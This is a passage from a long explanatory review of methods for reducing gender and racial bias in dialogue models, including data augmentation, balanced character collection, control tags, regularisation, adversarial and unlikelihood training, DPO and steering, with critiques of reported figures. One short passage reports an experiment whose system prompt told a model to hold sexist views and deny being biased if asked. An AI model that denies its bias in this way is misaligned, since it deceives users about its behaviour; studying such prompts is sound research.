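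In one test, the passage was about a child who would soon be eleven and could "rival most boys my age". When asked to rewrite it about a young adult, the model changed *eleven* to *twenty* and *boys* to *men*, while the crowdworker had changed only the number. The model also made mistakes, such as turning "A black Austin Powers" into the ungrammatical "A Asian Austin Powers".

Qian and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to rewrite the training data of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, and trained a new version from scratch. They compared the model's probabilities for different descriptions of people, such as descriptions of two genders, and measured bias as the percentage of comparisons with a significant difference. With a small training set, gender bias fell from 36.1% to 19.9%. With the full training set, ten times as large, gender bias fell only from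 40.6% to 35.7%, and age bias rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. Performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed.

The gain was smaller on the full dataset, so these results may not apply to current models, which learn from far more text. *FairFlow* (2024) removes the need for human-written examples, which was one obstacle to using such rewriting on a large scale.

Learned rewriting can also cover non-binary people, whom Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that word pairs leave out almost entirely. The crowdworkers in the study by Qian and colleagues could rewrite a passage about a woman to be about a non-binary person, usually with *they*. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) adds sentences with singular *they* to a grammar correction program's training data, since the program might otherwise mark the pronoun as an error.

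A newer approach keeps the word list and uses a language model to repair the swapped text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning on swapped text often makes a model less fluent. They think this is because the swapped sentences don't resemble the model's original training text.

Their program first swaps the gendered words as usual. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, then rephrases each sentence and adds context. Finally, the program discards the 30% of sentences that are most ambiguous for the smaller model whose bias is being reduced. To measure ambiguity, it samples several rephrasings of a sentence, groups those that mean the same thing and checks how widely the probability is spread across the different meanings.

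The table shows the results for two of the five models. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a stereotyped association above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The fluency score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| | BERT, stereotype score | BERT, fluency | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
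| Untreated | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-aware CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

The main benefit of context-aware CDA is fluency. Plain CDA lowered BERT's fluency score by more than 11 points, and the context-aware version recovered most of that loss, but the two versions differ in stereotyping by only about a point. Both leave BERT with most of its original bias. The larger model may also add its own stereotypes along with the extra context, and the filter would not catch them because a stereotype is seldom ambiguous.

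### Results with chatbots

Most of these experiments used non-dialogue models. Apart from Dinan and colleagues' comparison of methods on LIGHT, the most detailed results for dialogue come from Liu and colleagues, who retrained their generative Twitter chatbot with CDA. They did not retrain the ranking model, because developers can delete biased replies from the collection it chooses from.

The training set grew from 2.58 million to 4.20 million exchanges. The next table compares the chatbot before and after retraining. The gap is the difference between the two groups as a percentage of the figure for male prompts, so figures of 36.8% and 40.1% give a gap of 9.1%.

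| | Before, male prompts | Before, female prompts | Gap | After, male prompts | After, female prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 9.1% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 4.3% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 3.4% | 1.89% | 1.70% | 10.1% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 60.9% | 0.64% | 0.63% | 1.6% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 11.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 42.9% |
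| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 62.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.1% |

CDA roughly halved the gap in offensive replies, but the remaining gap is still statistically significant. The gap in strongly negative replies nearly disappeared. The gap in strongly positive replies tripled because such replies became rarer for all prompts, especially female ones, and this gap is also significant. After retraining, the gap in career words is large but not significant, because the chatbot hardly used any career words.

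The near-absence of career words and the fall of about 90% in family words are odd, because swapping *he* and *she* should not make a chatbot talk less about either subject. Perhaps its replies became blander, which would also explain the fall in strongly positive ones, but Liu and colleagues do not include variety of wording in this comparison. Two chatbots trained from different random starting points may also differ this much anyway. Training several on the original data and several on the augmented data would show whether the augmentation caused the change.

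It is also unclear why any gap in offensive replies remained, since Liu and colleagues used the same word list for the training data and the test. The gap may have come from the chatbot's initial word embeddings, which were trained on other, unbalanced text, or from errors with words such as *her*.

For race, the swaps again replaced standard spellings with ones such as *dis*. The gap is now expressed as a percentage of the figure for standard English.

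| | Before, standard English | Before, swapped words | Gap | After, standard English | After, swapped words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 26.1% | 27.1% | 3.9% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 0.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.51% | 2.06% | 17.9% | 2.40% | 2.42% | 0.6% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.39% | 0.47% | 18.0% | 0.63% | 0.62% | 0.6% |
| Pleasant words per 1,000 replies | 123 | 104 | 15.0% | 113 | 112 | 0.4% |
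| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies | 81 | 134 | 65.8% | 51 | 50 | 0.6% |

None of the remaining gaps is significant. The chatbot has evidently learned that *dis* means *this*, which is useful but is little evidence of how it would treat someone who actually writes in African American English. Replies also did not always improve as treatment became more equal, since strongly negative replies became more common for both versions.

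In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) extended CDA to religion and sexual orientation as well as race and gender. Annotators picked out stereotyped phrases from Reddit comments, and the researchers added copies about the dominant group, so that "that Muslim is dangerous" gained the counterpart "that Christian is dangerous". They then fine-tuned a small version of DialoGPT, a chatbot pre-trained on Reddit, on both the originals and the copies.

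Before CDA, DialoGPT assigned significantly higher probability to negative stereotypes about Jews and Muslims than to the same statements about Christians. CDA removed both differences, and the chatbot did about as well as before on two ordinary dialogue tasks. But CDA does this by training the chatbot on hostile statements about all three groups. A developer who wants a chatbot that insults neither Muslims nor Christians would have to remove the original statements or choose different text to copy.

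DialoGPT showed no significant bias for gender, race or sexual orientation before treatment. For these categories, CDA and the three other methods in the study tended to create a bias in the opposite direction, which was significant in a few cases. The treated chatbots associated *criminal* more with white people and *nurse* more with fathers. Barikeri and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure bias both before and after treating it.

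## Collecting balanced characters and dialogues

Dinan and colleagues paid people to write new characters and dialogues that lean toward women, to offset the LIGHT dataset's lean toward men. They call this method positive-bias data collection. They also used counterfactual data augmentation, which reuses a dataset's existing conversations.

### How the researchers collected the new material

Workers first rewrote each gendered persona for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen, for example. They also swapped the gender of other people mentioned in the persona, so a woman described in relation to her father became a man described in relation to his mother. They left the rest of the persona unchanged.

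A rewritten set can mention men and women equally often and still describe the women in sexist ways, so the researchers also asked workers to invent characters. They gave the workers examples that paired a gender-neutral role, such as *adventurer*, with the persona of a woman who longs to explore the world. They asked for "strong and diverse descriptions" and told the workers to avoid anything hateful, offensive or stereotypical.

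Workers then wrote dialogues for the characters. The researchers chose female characters more often than male ones. They also encouraged workers to assume that men and women are socially, economically and politically equal, which was possible because LIGHT's world is invented. This produced 507 dialogues with 6,658 utterances, about 6% the size of the original dataset.

### Three men for every woman

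Crowdworkers invented three times as many male characters as female ones. Dinan and colleagues see this as evidence that the available crowdworkers have persistent biases.

LIGHT originally had 1.6 male characters for every female one, which is high even for crowdworkers. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) counted 4,231 male and 3,127 female protagonists in a collection of very short stories written by people, and Beguš counted 350 male and 256 female characters in her 250 crowdworker stories. Both ratios are about 1.4 to one.

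The instructions may have worsened the gender imbalance. The wording that Dinan and colleagues print includes a request for strong characters but not for women, and in a medieval world "strong" may suggest knights and warriors. Apart from the examples, nobody seems to have asked the workers for female characters. A control group given the same task without the word "strong" would have shown how much of the imbalance was due to the workers.

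### Counts that do not add up

Dinan and colleagues say they left out all the male characters invented in this way because including them would have made the imbalance worse, but their results table shows otherwise.

| | Female characters | Male characters | Neutral characters | All characters | References to women | References to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIGHT | 159 | 258 | 1,460 | 1,877 | 439 | 1,238 |
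| Rewritten personas | 336 | 230 | 694 | 1,260 | 1,419 | 1,030 |
| Invented characters | 151 | 120 | 1,448 | 1,719 | 357 | 275 |
| Total | 646 | 608 | 3,602 | 4,856 | 2,215 | 2,543 |

The table still lists 120 invented men. Its two middle rows add up to 2,979 characters, but the researchers write that they added 2,629. The difference of 350 is exactly the number of male characters in those two rows, so 2,629 looks like a count of the new characters who are not male.

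If the researchers did leave out all 350, the enlarged dataset has 646 women and 258 men, or 2.5 women for every man, which contradicts their statement that it is approximately balanced. If they kept the men in the table, the dataset is balanced, but they did not discard all the invented ones. The project page offers the new dialogues as an optional addition to the training data, so developers who use them should count the male and female characters themselves.

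The counts for the rewritten personas are also hard to explain. Swapping the gender of 258 men and 159 women should produce 258 women and 159 men, but the table lists more of both, plus 694 neutral characters. Some of the neutral characters may be servants whose personas were changed to mention a queen instead of a king. That would not explain the 1,030 references to men, since swapping every gender in the original personas would produce only 439.

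If the table is correct, the male share of references to people fell from 74% to 53%. Most of the drop came from the rewriting, which supplied 1,419 of the 1,776 added references to women. The invented characters contributed much less, and only 9% of them are recognisably female, about the same proportion as in the original game.

### Compared with automatic swapping

People rewriting text by hand avoid most of the grammatical errors that come from swapping words using a list, such as "him friends cheek". In the larger rewriting project by Qian and colleagues, workers who rewrote the same passage agreed on about 95% of the words, though much of that agreement is expected because most words in a passage don't need to change. Better evidence of quality comes from four experts who checked 300 of the rewrites and found the quality relatively high.

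Collecting text from people takes more work than swapping words automatically. The rewriting project took five months and required a qualification test for each stage, while a program can swap the words in a dataset of LIGHT's size almost immediately. Dinan and colleagues don't report what they spent, but they collected only 507 dialogues, whereas automatic swapping copied every dialogue that contained a gendered word.

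An addition this small can hardly change the balance of the whole dataset. If the new dialogues used gendered words as often as the old ones, and half of those words were male, the male share of LIGHT's gendered words would fall from 73.4% to about 72%. If all of them were female, the male share would still be 69%. Reaching 50% this way would take about 52,000 utterances with no male words, nearly eight times as many as the workers wrote. This helps explain why a model trained with the new dialogues as its only remedy still produced mostly male words.

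Developers could train the model on the new dialogues more often than on the old ones, but this would repeat the same 507 conversations many times.

Most of the new characters also never speak in the dialogues. Each dialogue has two speakers, so at most 1,014 different characters can appear, about a third of those in the table. A dialogue model learns from a persona by seeing what the character says, so characters without dialogue have no effect on it.

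The best argument for paying writers is that they can create new content. Swapping gendered words in LIGHT gives female characters the lives written for male characters, and vice versa, but it cannot create a life that neither had. Writers can also fit a conversation to its character from the start, whereas in a swapped copy a queen receives the same replies that a king received.

### Women written to order

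It is less clear that "strong" women were the right new content for LIGHT. A woman who goes on ambitious adventures closely resembles a male adventurer with the pronouns changed, so a program can create her automatically if the dataset already has such a man. Ordinary women with jobs, such as a bored guard or a blacksmith who overcharges, would be harder to create this way, because LIGHT's writers may have left the gender of such characters open.

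The invented characters seem more independent. The original personas contain about nine gendered references for every ten characters, and the invented ones contain fewer than four. This fits the researchers' aim of creating women who are not defined by their husbands and fathers, although shorter personas would also reduce the number of references. Dinan and colleagues print only one example, the adventurer, so readers cannot judge whether the women have personalities as well as ambitions.

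Counting female characters does not measure how writers portray them. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared protagonists in stories by people and by GPT-3.5. In both, descriptions of female protagonists were more strongly associated with appearance, less strongly associated with intellect, and scored lower for dominance than descriptions of male protagonists. Scoring the women invented for LIGHT in the same way would show whether the instructions changed how workers portray women.

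The method does little about stereotypes of men. One original persona describes an average village man who does whatever work the king requires and spends his nights in the pub with his fellow men. Rewriting adds a woman who does the same. It also helps by turning some of the wives who cook and clean into husbands. But the researchers asked for independent women, and not for men who are gentle, frightened or good with children.

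Discarding the invented men was also wasteful. Workers had been told to avoid stereotypes when writing them, so they may have been better than the men already in LIGHT. If the 151 women in the table are all that workers wrote, there were about 450 men. The researchers could have kept about 300 of them and had the other 150 or so rewritten as women, which would have doubled the number of invented women to about 300, roughly equal to the number of men.

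### Choices for a new collection

Designers of a new collection should set quotas for each role as well as for the whole cast. The prompts for Beguš's stories were about someone who creates an artificial human. Of all the characters, 41% were female, but the creator was a woman in only 10% of the stories, while the artificial human was female in 69%. Similarly, a fantasy game could have equal numbers of men and women but make all the women kitchen servants. Its designers would need separate targets for rulers, guards, merchants and servants, and should stop accepting male guards once that quota is full.

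The simplest way to fill a quota is to assign the gender along with the role. Dinan and colleagues did this when they built the test set for their gender classifier, and obtained 396 lines spoken as a man and 371 spoken as a woman. They warn that people may portray a gender other than their own inauthentically. One worker who had to make a chef sound male turned him into a "chef and nfl player". That task rewarded obvious clues, so an ordinary writing task would probably produce fewer.

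Assigning race to characters requires more caution. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes an experiment in which Black and white Americans wrote self-descriptions, both as themselves and as an imagined person of a given race. The descriptions of an imagined Black person contained the most stereotypes. Designers who want Black characters should therefore hire Black writers rather than assign the identity to whoever accepts the task.

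It may be better to assign a character's gender after writing the persona. Rennick and colleagues recommend that game developers do something similar. LIGHT had 1,460 gender-neutral characters, and leaving aside the trees and animals, researchers could have made half of them women by adding a few words to each persona. That could have added several hundred women whose writers had no chance to stereotype them as women. The researchers would still have had to check the existing dialogues, since some players chose a gender for their character as they spoke.

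Hiring more women is unlikely to balance the cast by itself. Beguš found no general relation between a writer's gender and the gender of the characters, although white women made the creator female somewhat more often. Fast and colleagues found that the stereotypes in men's and women's Wattpad stories correlated at 0.98, so hiring more women would probably not remove stereotypes either. There are other good reasons to hire a varied group of writers, but it is not a reliable substitute for quotas.

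The choice of reviewers may matter more. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which collected judgements of sexism in Arabic comments, put at least one woman in each group of three annotators, citing evidence that gender can affect such judgements. Every group ended up with two men and one woman, so the men could still outvote her. The paper also gave annotators a definition of sexism and described five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, whereas LIGHT's annotators had to rely on their own definitions.

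Prompts deserve more effort than recruitment, because of the four factors that Beguš tested (the prompt and the writer's gender, age and education), only the prompt predicted the gender of the artificial human. It was female more often when the creator was also the one who fell in love. Neither prompt mentioned gender, so gender-neutral wording can still skew the characters' gender. An easy precaution would be to try several versions of a prompt, collect a hundred characters with each, and count the genders.

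Adding more examples to the instructions is not enough. One dataset studied by Parmar and colleagues had 18 examples, 72% of which shared a pattern, and workers used that pattern in 85% of the training questions. The researchers suggest keeping a growing pool of varied contributions and showing each worker a different random sample. For characters, the sample should contain equal numbers of men and women in each role. Otherwise, if the pool fills up with three men for every woman, the next workers will write characters in the same ratio.

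A designer also has to make sure that people do the writing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed text written by language models. The true proportion could be higher, since the most experienced researchers noticed it more often, or lower, since people who worry about the problem were more likely to answer. In a project meant to add women, text pasted from a model could restore the imbalance. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) found 513 feminine animal characters and 9,673 masculine ones in 23,800 stories by six models.

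None of the usual precautions against workers using language models is reliable. Researchers warn workers, disable pasting or look for suspiciously fast answers, but a warning can give them the idea, and detection programs make mistakes. Some of the researchers surveyed recommend short, interesting tasks, which workers have less reason to give to a model. For a few hundred dialogues, a small in-house group whose work the designer checks regularly may be better.

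Documentation is easier to write during collection than to reconstruct afterwards. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) includes a data statement, a short summary of why the researchers chose the texts, who wrote them and who labelled them. It lists the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics, but has no information about who wrote the texts in one of the two source datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their rules for excluding text and compare the results before and after exclusion. A list of the characters discarded from LIGHT would have shown whether the 120 invented men are in the dataset.

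## Steering the model during training and generation

Swapping words and adding new characters change only the fine-tuning data. Developers can also change what the model learns to favour during training, or give it an extra signal each time it writes a reply. These methods act on the model itself, so in principle they can offset a bias regardless of its source.

### Tagging replies by their gendered words

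For bias control, Dinan and colleagues first used word lists to sort every reply in the dataset into one of four bins. Most replies in LIGHT's test set contain no gendered words.

| Gendered words in the reply | Share of test set |
|---|---|
| Neither male nor female | 60.65% |
| Male only | 27.21% |
| Female only | 7.61% |
| Both | 4.63% |

During training, a program adds a tag for the reply's bin to the end of the conversation so far, and the model predicts the reply from both. Replies with the female-only tag contain at least one female word and no male words, so the model learns to produce such replies when given that tag. When the model is in use, there is no reply to sort, so the developer chooses the tag. Researchers had already used such tags to control other properties of a text, such as its length.

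If a traveller in the game asks, "Who keeps this gate?", a model given the tag for no gendered words might answer, "I do, and it is shut for the night." With the tag for male words only, it might answer, "My father does, by order of the king", and with the tag for female words only, "My sister does, and she is asleep." With the tag for both, it might answer, "My sister does, by order of the king."

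The model's actual replies are less clear-cut. After a character gave her name as Abigail, the untreated model said it had the same name and was king. With the female-only tag, the model said it was the queen's daughter. In another conversation, an owl asked a ghost, played by the model, whether it remembered being a man or a woman. The untreated model said it was not a man but a man of the forest. With the tag for neither gender, it said it didn't remember.

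The researchers tested the tags by having the model answer the same conversations once with each tag. This model had also been trained on swapped copies and the newly collected dialogues. The table covers the conversations in which the crowdworker's reply contained no gendered words.

| Tag | Gendered words | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model, no tag | 2.37% | 88% |
| Neither | 0.14% | 64% |
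| Male only | 6.47% | 98% |
| Female only | 4.77% | 12% |
| Both | 9.53% | 53% |

The tags clearly work, but someone has to choose which one to use. In their main comparison of methods, Dinan and colleagues gave the model the tag that matched the crowdworker's actual reply, which isn't available in advance in a game. If the developer always chooses "neither", characters almost never mention a king or a queen, so the dialogue still lacks the women missing from LIGHT. If the developer always chooses "both", nearly one word in ten is gendered, about ten times the rate in LIGHT.

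A compromise would be to draw a tag at random for each reply, keeping LIGHT's proportions but giving the male-only and female-only tags equal shares of about 17%. That should bring the male share close to half. But a random tag ignores the conversation, so when a player asks about the king, the reply would get the female-only tag about one time in six.

Bias control also relies on the word lists, so it misses stereotypes expressed without gendered words. The wife's remarks about dust go in the bin for text with neither male nor female words, so the supposedly neutral tag leads the model to produce more remarks like them. Dinan and colleagues suggest that a classifier for sexism could assign the tags instead. The result would then depend on whether the classifier can recognise a stereotype that human annotators missed.

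### Pulling paired words together

Liu and colleagues' embedding regularisation changes how the model represents gendered words. The embeddings of *he* and *she*, the lists of numbers that stand for them, normally differ. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for that difference to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_{reg} = L_{ori} + k \sum_{(w_i, w_i') \in \mathcal{W}} \lVert e_{w_i} - e_{w_i'} \rVert_2$$

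$L_{ori}$ is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model predicts the training replies badly. $\mathcal{W}$ is the list of word pairs, $e_w$ is the embedding of the word $w$, and the double bars give the distance between two embeddings. The constant $k$, set to 0.5 here, is the weight of the penalty.

This chatbot's embeddings have 300 numbers each, but this example uses two. If *he* is (1, 2) and *she* is (4, 6), the distance between them is 5 and the pair adds 2.5 to the loss. Training can remove this penalty by moving both words to the same point, such as (2.5, 4). Doing so raises the ordinary loss only to the extent that the difference between *he* and *she* helps predict replies.

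The results look like a complete success, with no gap between the genders on any measure. The Twitter chatbot gave offensive replies to 22.98% of male prompts and the same share of female prompts, down from 36.8% and 40.1%. The rates of strongly positive replies (1.82%) and strongly negative replies (0.08%) were also the same for both genders, as were the numbers of career and family words.

Two sets of 300,000 replies would hardly ever match this closely if the chatbot treated men and women differently but fairly. The chatbot probably no longer distinguishes *he* from *she*. Both versions of a prompt would then be the same input and get the same reply, which is enough to pass the fairness test.

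In their later paper on adversarial learning, Liu and colleagues confirm that the replies to the two versions are almost identical. One message is about a poor boy who is sick, and its counterpart is about a poor girl. The treated chatbot answers each by saying "I don't think she is" twice. Halving the penalty's weight to 0.25 did little to make the replies differ again. Across 30,000 pairs of Twitter prompts, the number of offensive replies to the two versions differed by about two.

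Reducing bias can also make a chatbot treat men and women equally but worse than before. When the researchers trained a chatbot on conversations from Reddit's film forum, embedding regularisation raised the rate of offensive replies from 21.3% for men and 27.3% for women to 48.1% for both.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the method makes replies less varied. They measure variety as the number of different words in all the replies divided by the total number of words. This ratio fell from 0.76% to 0.52% on Twitter but rose from 0.16% to 0.23% on Reddit, so it is less certain that the method reduces variety than that it removes gender from the replies.

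For race, the penalty pulled together the embeddings of pairs such as *this* and *dis*. The gaps nearly vanished, with offensive replies at 17.99% for standard English and 18.03% for the swapped words. Small gaps may remain because some pairs contain phrases, such as *very good*, that have no single embedding to move. Losing the distinction matters less here, since *this* and *dis* mean the same thing.

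### Training against an adversary

Liu and colleagues point out that a chatbot that cannot tell men from women may write that "he gave birth to a baby". They train their 2020 system, Debiased-Chat, in three stages. It is meant to keep gender differences they consider reasonable, such as the word *actress*, and remove biased ones, such as calling only the woman jealous.

In the first stage, the researchers collected lines whose gendered words were all male or all female, then filtered out those with offensive language, strong emotion, or career or family words. This left 288,255 lines from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit. The researchers defined the signs of gender that remained in these lines as acceptable.

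In the second stage, a neural network learns to compress each line into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct the line from them. The researchers train it to put the signs of gender into 200 of the numbers and everything else into the other 800. One classifier predicts the line's gender from the 200, and the network is trained to make this prediction accurate. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts gender from the 800. The researchers alternate between training the adversary to detect gender and training the network to make the adversary's predictions no better than chance. Two more classifiers keep the line's ordinary content out of the 200.

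The third stage applies the same contest to the chatbot. The chatbot replies to a message about a man or a woman, and the trained network splits the reply into its two parts. If the chatbot calls mainly women jealous, the word *jealous* should be encoded in the 800 numbers, because the network never learned it as an acceptable sign of gender. The adversary can then use those numbers to work out whether the message was about a man or a woman, and training penalises the chatbot when it can. Training also encourages the chatbot to keep using words such as *actress*, because a classifier that sees only the 200 numbers should still be able to identify the gender.

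In each round, the researchers update the adversary twice, then the chatbot twice, and then give the chatbot one step of ordinary training on messages without gendered words, so that its other conversation doesn't deteriorate. They stop when the chatbot passes a fairness test.

The second stage separated gender from the rest of the text well but incompletely. A new classifier identified the gender of 97.1% of the Twitter lines and nearly all of the Reddit lines from the 200 numbers. It was still right for 68.0% of the Twitter lines and 60.0% of the Reddit lines when given the other 800. Liu and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which understates the 68% result unless one gender was much more common in the test lines.

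They then tested the chatbots with 30,000 pairs of messages from each site. Each cell gives the figure for messages about men, then for messages about women.

| | Twitter, untreated | Twitter, Debiased-Chat | Reddit, untreated | Reddit, Debiased-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 17.5% / 22.3% | 12.8% / 13.3% | 21.3% / 27.3% | 17.4% / 17.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 12.2% / 4.6% | 3.3% / 2.9% | 0.34% / 0.24% | 0.75% / 0.77% |
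| Strongly negative replies | 0.37% / 1.87% | 0.08% / 0.07% | 0.05% / 0.18% | 0.03% / 0.03% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 14 / 2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 202 / 138 | 150 / 113 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 32 / 150 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.03 |

Only the gap in strongly positive replies on Twitter remains statistically significant. Offensive replies became rarer for both genders on both sites, and the wording became more varied. Debiased-Chat is much better than embedding regularisation by these figures.

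The test favors the method, though, because it counts offensive replies, strong emotion, and career and family words, which are the same things the filter removed in the first stage and the researchers checked before they stopped training. A bias that shows in some other way, such as comments about women's looks, could go undetected.

The printed examples suggest that rewarding a chatbot for revealing gender will sometimes make it do so where gender is irrelevant. In reply to the message about the sick boy, Debiased-Chat says that he is a very handsome man. For the sick girl, it says that it loves her and that she is a beautiful woman, and then repeats that she is beautiful. Liu and colleagues count this as a success, and they call a competing chatbot's answer dull because it said "I'm so sorry" in both cases. Most parents would prefer that answer, and a sick child's gender is no reason to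 change the reply.

Differences between the untreated chatbots also raise a doubt about both papers. The 2019 and 2020 versions are the same size and were trained on the same Twitter conversations, yet the first gave offensive replies to 36.8% of prompts about men and the second to 17.5%. Strongly positive replies were almost equally common for both genders in 2019, but more than twice as common for men in 2020. Different test messages and training details may explain some of this, but if an untreated chatbot can vary so much, results from a single treated one are weak evidence for any method.

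### Penalising or tagging overused words

Word pairs don't help when a chatbot talks about shopping whenever it meets someone named Danielle, because "shopping" has no male counterpart. Smith and Williams therefore used BlenderBot's conversations with itself to choose which words to treat. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they divided its frequency in self-chats that began with one gender's names by its frequency in all the self-chats.

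Suppose a chatbot produces *broccoli* 12 times per million tokens after women's names, 8 times after men's, and 10 times overall. Dividing by the overall rate gives ratios of 1.2 for women and 0.8 for men, so the chatbot overuses the word by 20% after women's names.

Their first use of these ratios was a form of controlled generation that resembles bias control. They averaged the ratios of the tokens in each line and tagged the line "bias" if the average exceeded 1.008, and "no_bias" otherwise. They fine-tuned BlenderBot on the tagged conversations and then always used the "no_bias" tag. In a second version, a gender classifier chose the tags. If the classifier was more than 55% confident that a man or a woman was speaking or listening, the tag named the speaker and the gender. All other lines were tagged "neutral", and they used this tag for every new reply.

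Averaging can miss a stereotype in a long line that it would catch in a short one. If *broccoli* is the only unbalanced token in a line of ten, the average is 1.02 and the line counts as biased. In a line of thirty tokens, the same word brings the average to only 1.007, and the line does not count as biased.

Unlikelihood training, the other method, needs no tag. Ordinary training raises the probability of the word that comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives to an unwanted word, commonly

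$$-\log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is that probability. The penalty is close to zero for a word the model would hardly ever choose and rises steeply as the word becomes certain. Smith and Williams made it proportional to the overuse, so *waitress* after a woman's name would cost the model more than *broccoli* if the chatbot overused it more.

The researchers tried two versions of the penalty. The token-level version penalises one upcoming word at a time, always after text from the training conversations. In use, though, the chatbot continues its own text, which may differ from anything in the training conversations. The sequence-level version allows for this by picking a random point in the conversation, letting the chatbot finish the line, and penalising every overused token in the result.

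Both approaches use Smith and Williams's broad definition of bias, so they suppress harmless differences along with harmful ones. They can also make conversation stilted, which may be why crowdworkers found the unlikelihood-trained chatbot slightly less human. Smith and Williams recommend unlikelihood training for bias that goes beyond names, controlled generation when chat quality matters most, and name scrambling for tasks such as scheduling meetings, where a name should make no difference.

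### What current chatbots use

Developers of current chatbots still lower the probability of unwanted text during training, but they usually judge whole replies instead of counting words. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example contains a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Training makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies DPO to a model that rewrites biased sentences, with the less biased version as the better reply. Unlikelihood training is similar, but it can penalize a harmless word because of its count, even if nobody objects to it.

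Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of fixed pairs. *BiasGRPO* (2026) compares several replies to the same prompt and rewards the model for less biased ones. This raised the model's score on the gender questions of a bias benchmark from 0.410 to 0.445, compared with 0.414 for DPO and 0.430 for PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. On a second gender benchmark, BiasGRPO was the only one of the three methods that improved on the untreated model, though its gains on both benchmarks were small.

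General training toward preferred replies can also reduce bias, even when it doesn't target gender. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who typed only "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. After reinforcement learning, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers caution that one pair of replies proves nothing, but their larger tests also suggest that reinforcement learning reduces bias. Part of the improvement in this example is that the model learned to answer the question, which left less room for stereotyped content.

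Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Uphold fairness" among the spec's rules.

The nearest successor to the control tag is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. Dinan and colleagues' model had to learn what each tag meant from thousands of tagged examples, whereas a current model can already follow instructions in plain language. The prompt for Claude 3, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, stated that Claude "doesn't engage in stereotyping". The one in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is milder. It tells the model to be "wary of humor or creative content built on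 stereotypes", which would presumably still allow a novelist to include a sexist merchant.

Developers can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. When Claude Fable 5 responded less well than its predecessors to conversations about suicide, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt. The model's responses to prompts about bias were similar to those of earlier models.

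A prompt can add bias, just as a male-only tag can make a model mention more kings. For an experiment on students' writing, *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used one prompt that told a model not to suggest stereotypical jobs and another that told it to believe men are suited to leadership and women to supportive roles. The second prompt also told the model to deny being biased if asked.

Prompting a model to be fair is less dependable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models as hiring managers and tried to reduce their bias by either asking them to explain their decisions or adding a statement in favour of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither remedy removed the bias or consistently reduced it compared with the original prompt. Hiring differs from dialogue, but the result gives game developers reason to doubt that one sentence about stereotypes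 will be enough.

Embedding regularisation has a more distant relative in activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it writes. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the method for the language model GPT-2 Large. The researchers run neutral and biased sentences through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), and subtract one average from the other:

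$$\vec{v}_s = \bar{a}_{\text{neutral}} - \bar{a}_{\text{biased}}$$

During generation, they add this vector to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a strength they choose. A developer can turn steering up, down or off, and it leaves the model's knowledge of gender intact, whereas Liu and colleagues' penalty permanently merges *he* and *she*. *BiasGym* (2025) combines steering with something like a tag. It fine-tunes a special token to carry a particular bias, then uses biased and unbiased paragraphs to calculate a vector that steers the model away from that bias.

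The best evidence for steering concerns dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in six models, and steering did best on every measure of bias in all six. One measure, based on the probabilities the models assign to text, fell by 7% to 21% with steering and by 3% to 10% with fine-tuning. Even with steering, when the preceding text was in African American English, the models continued in that dialect only 50% to 66% of the time and in standard English otherwise.

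Adversarial training of the kind used in Debiased-Chat has no obvious successor. Reinforcement learning also uses one model to evaluate another's output, but the evaluating model usually scores the quality of a reply instead of predicting whom it is about.

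## Checking whether debiasing worked

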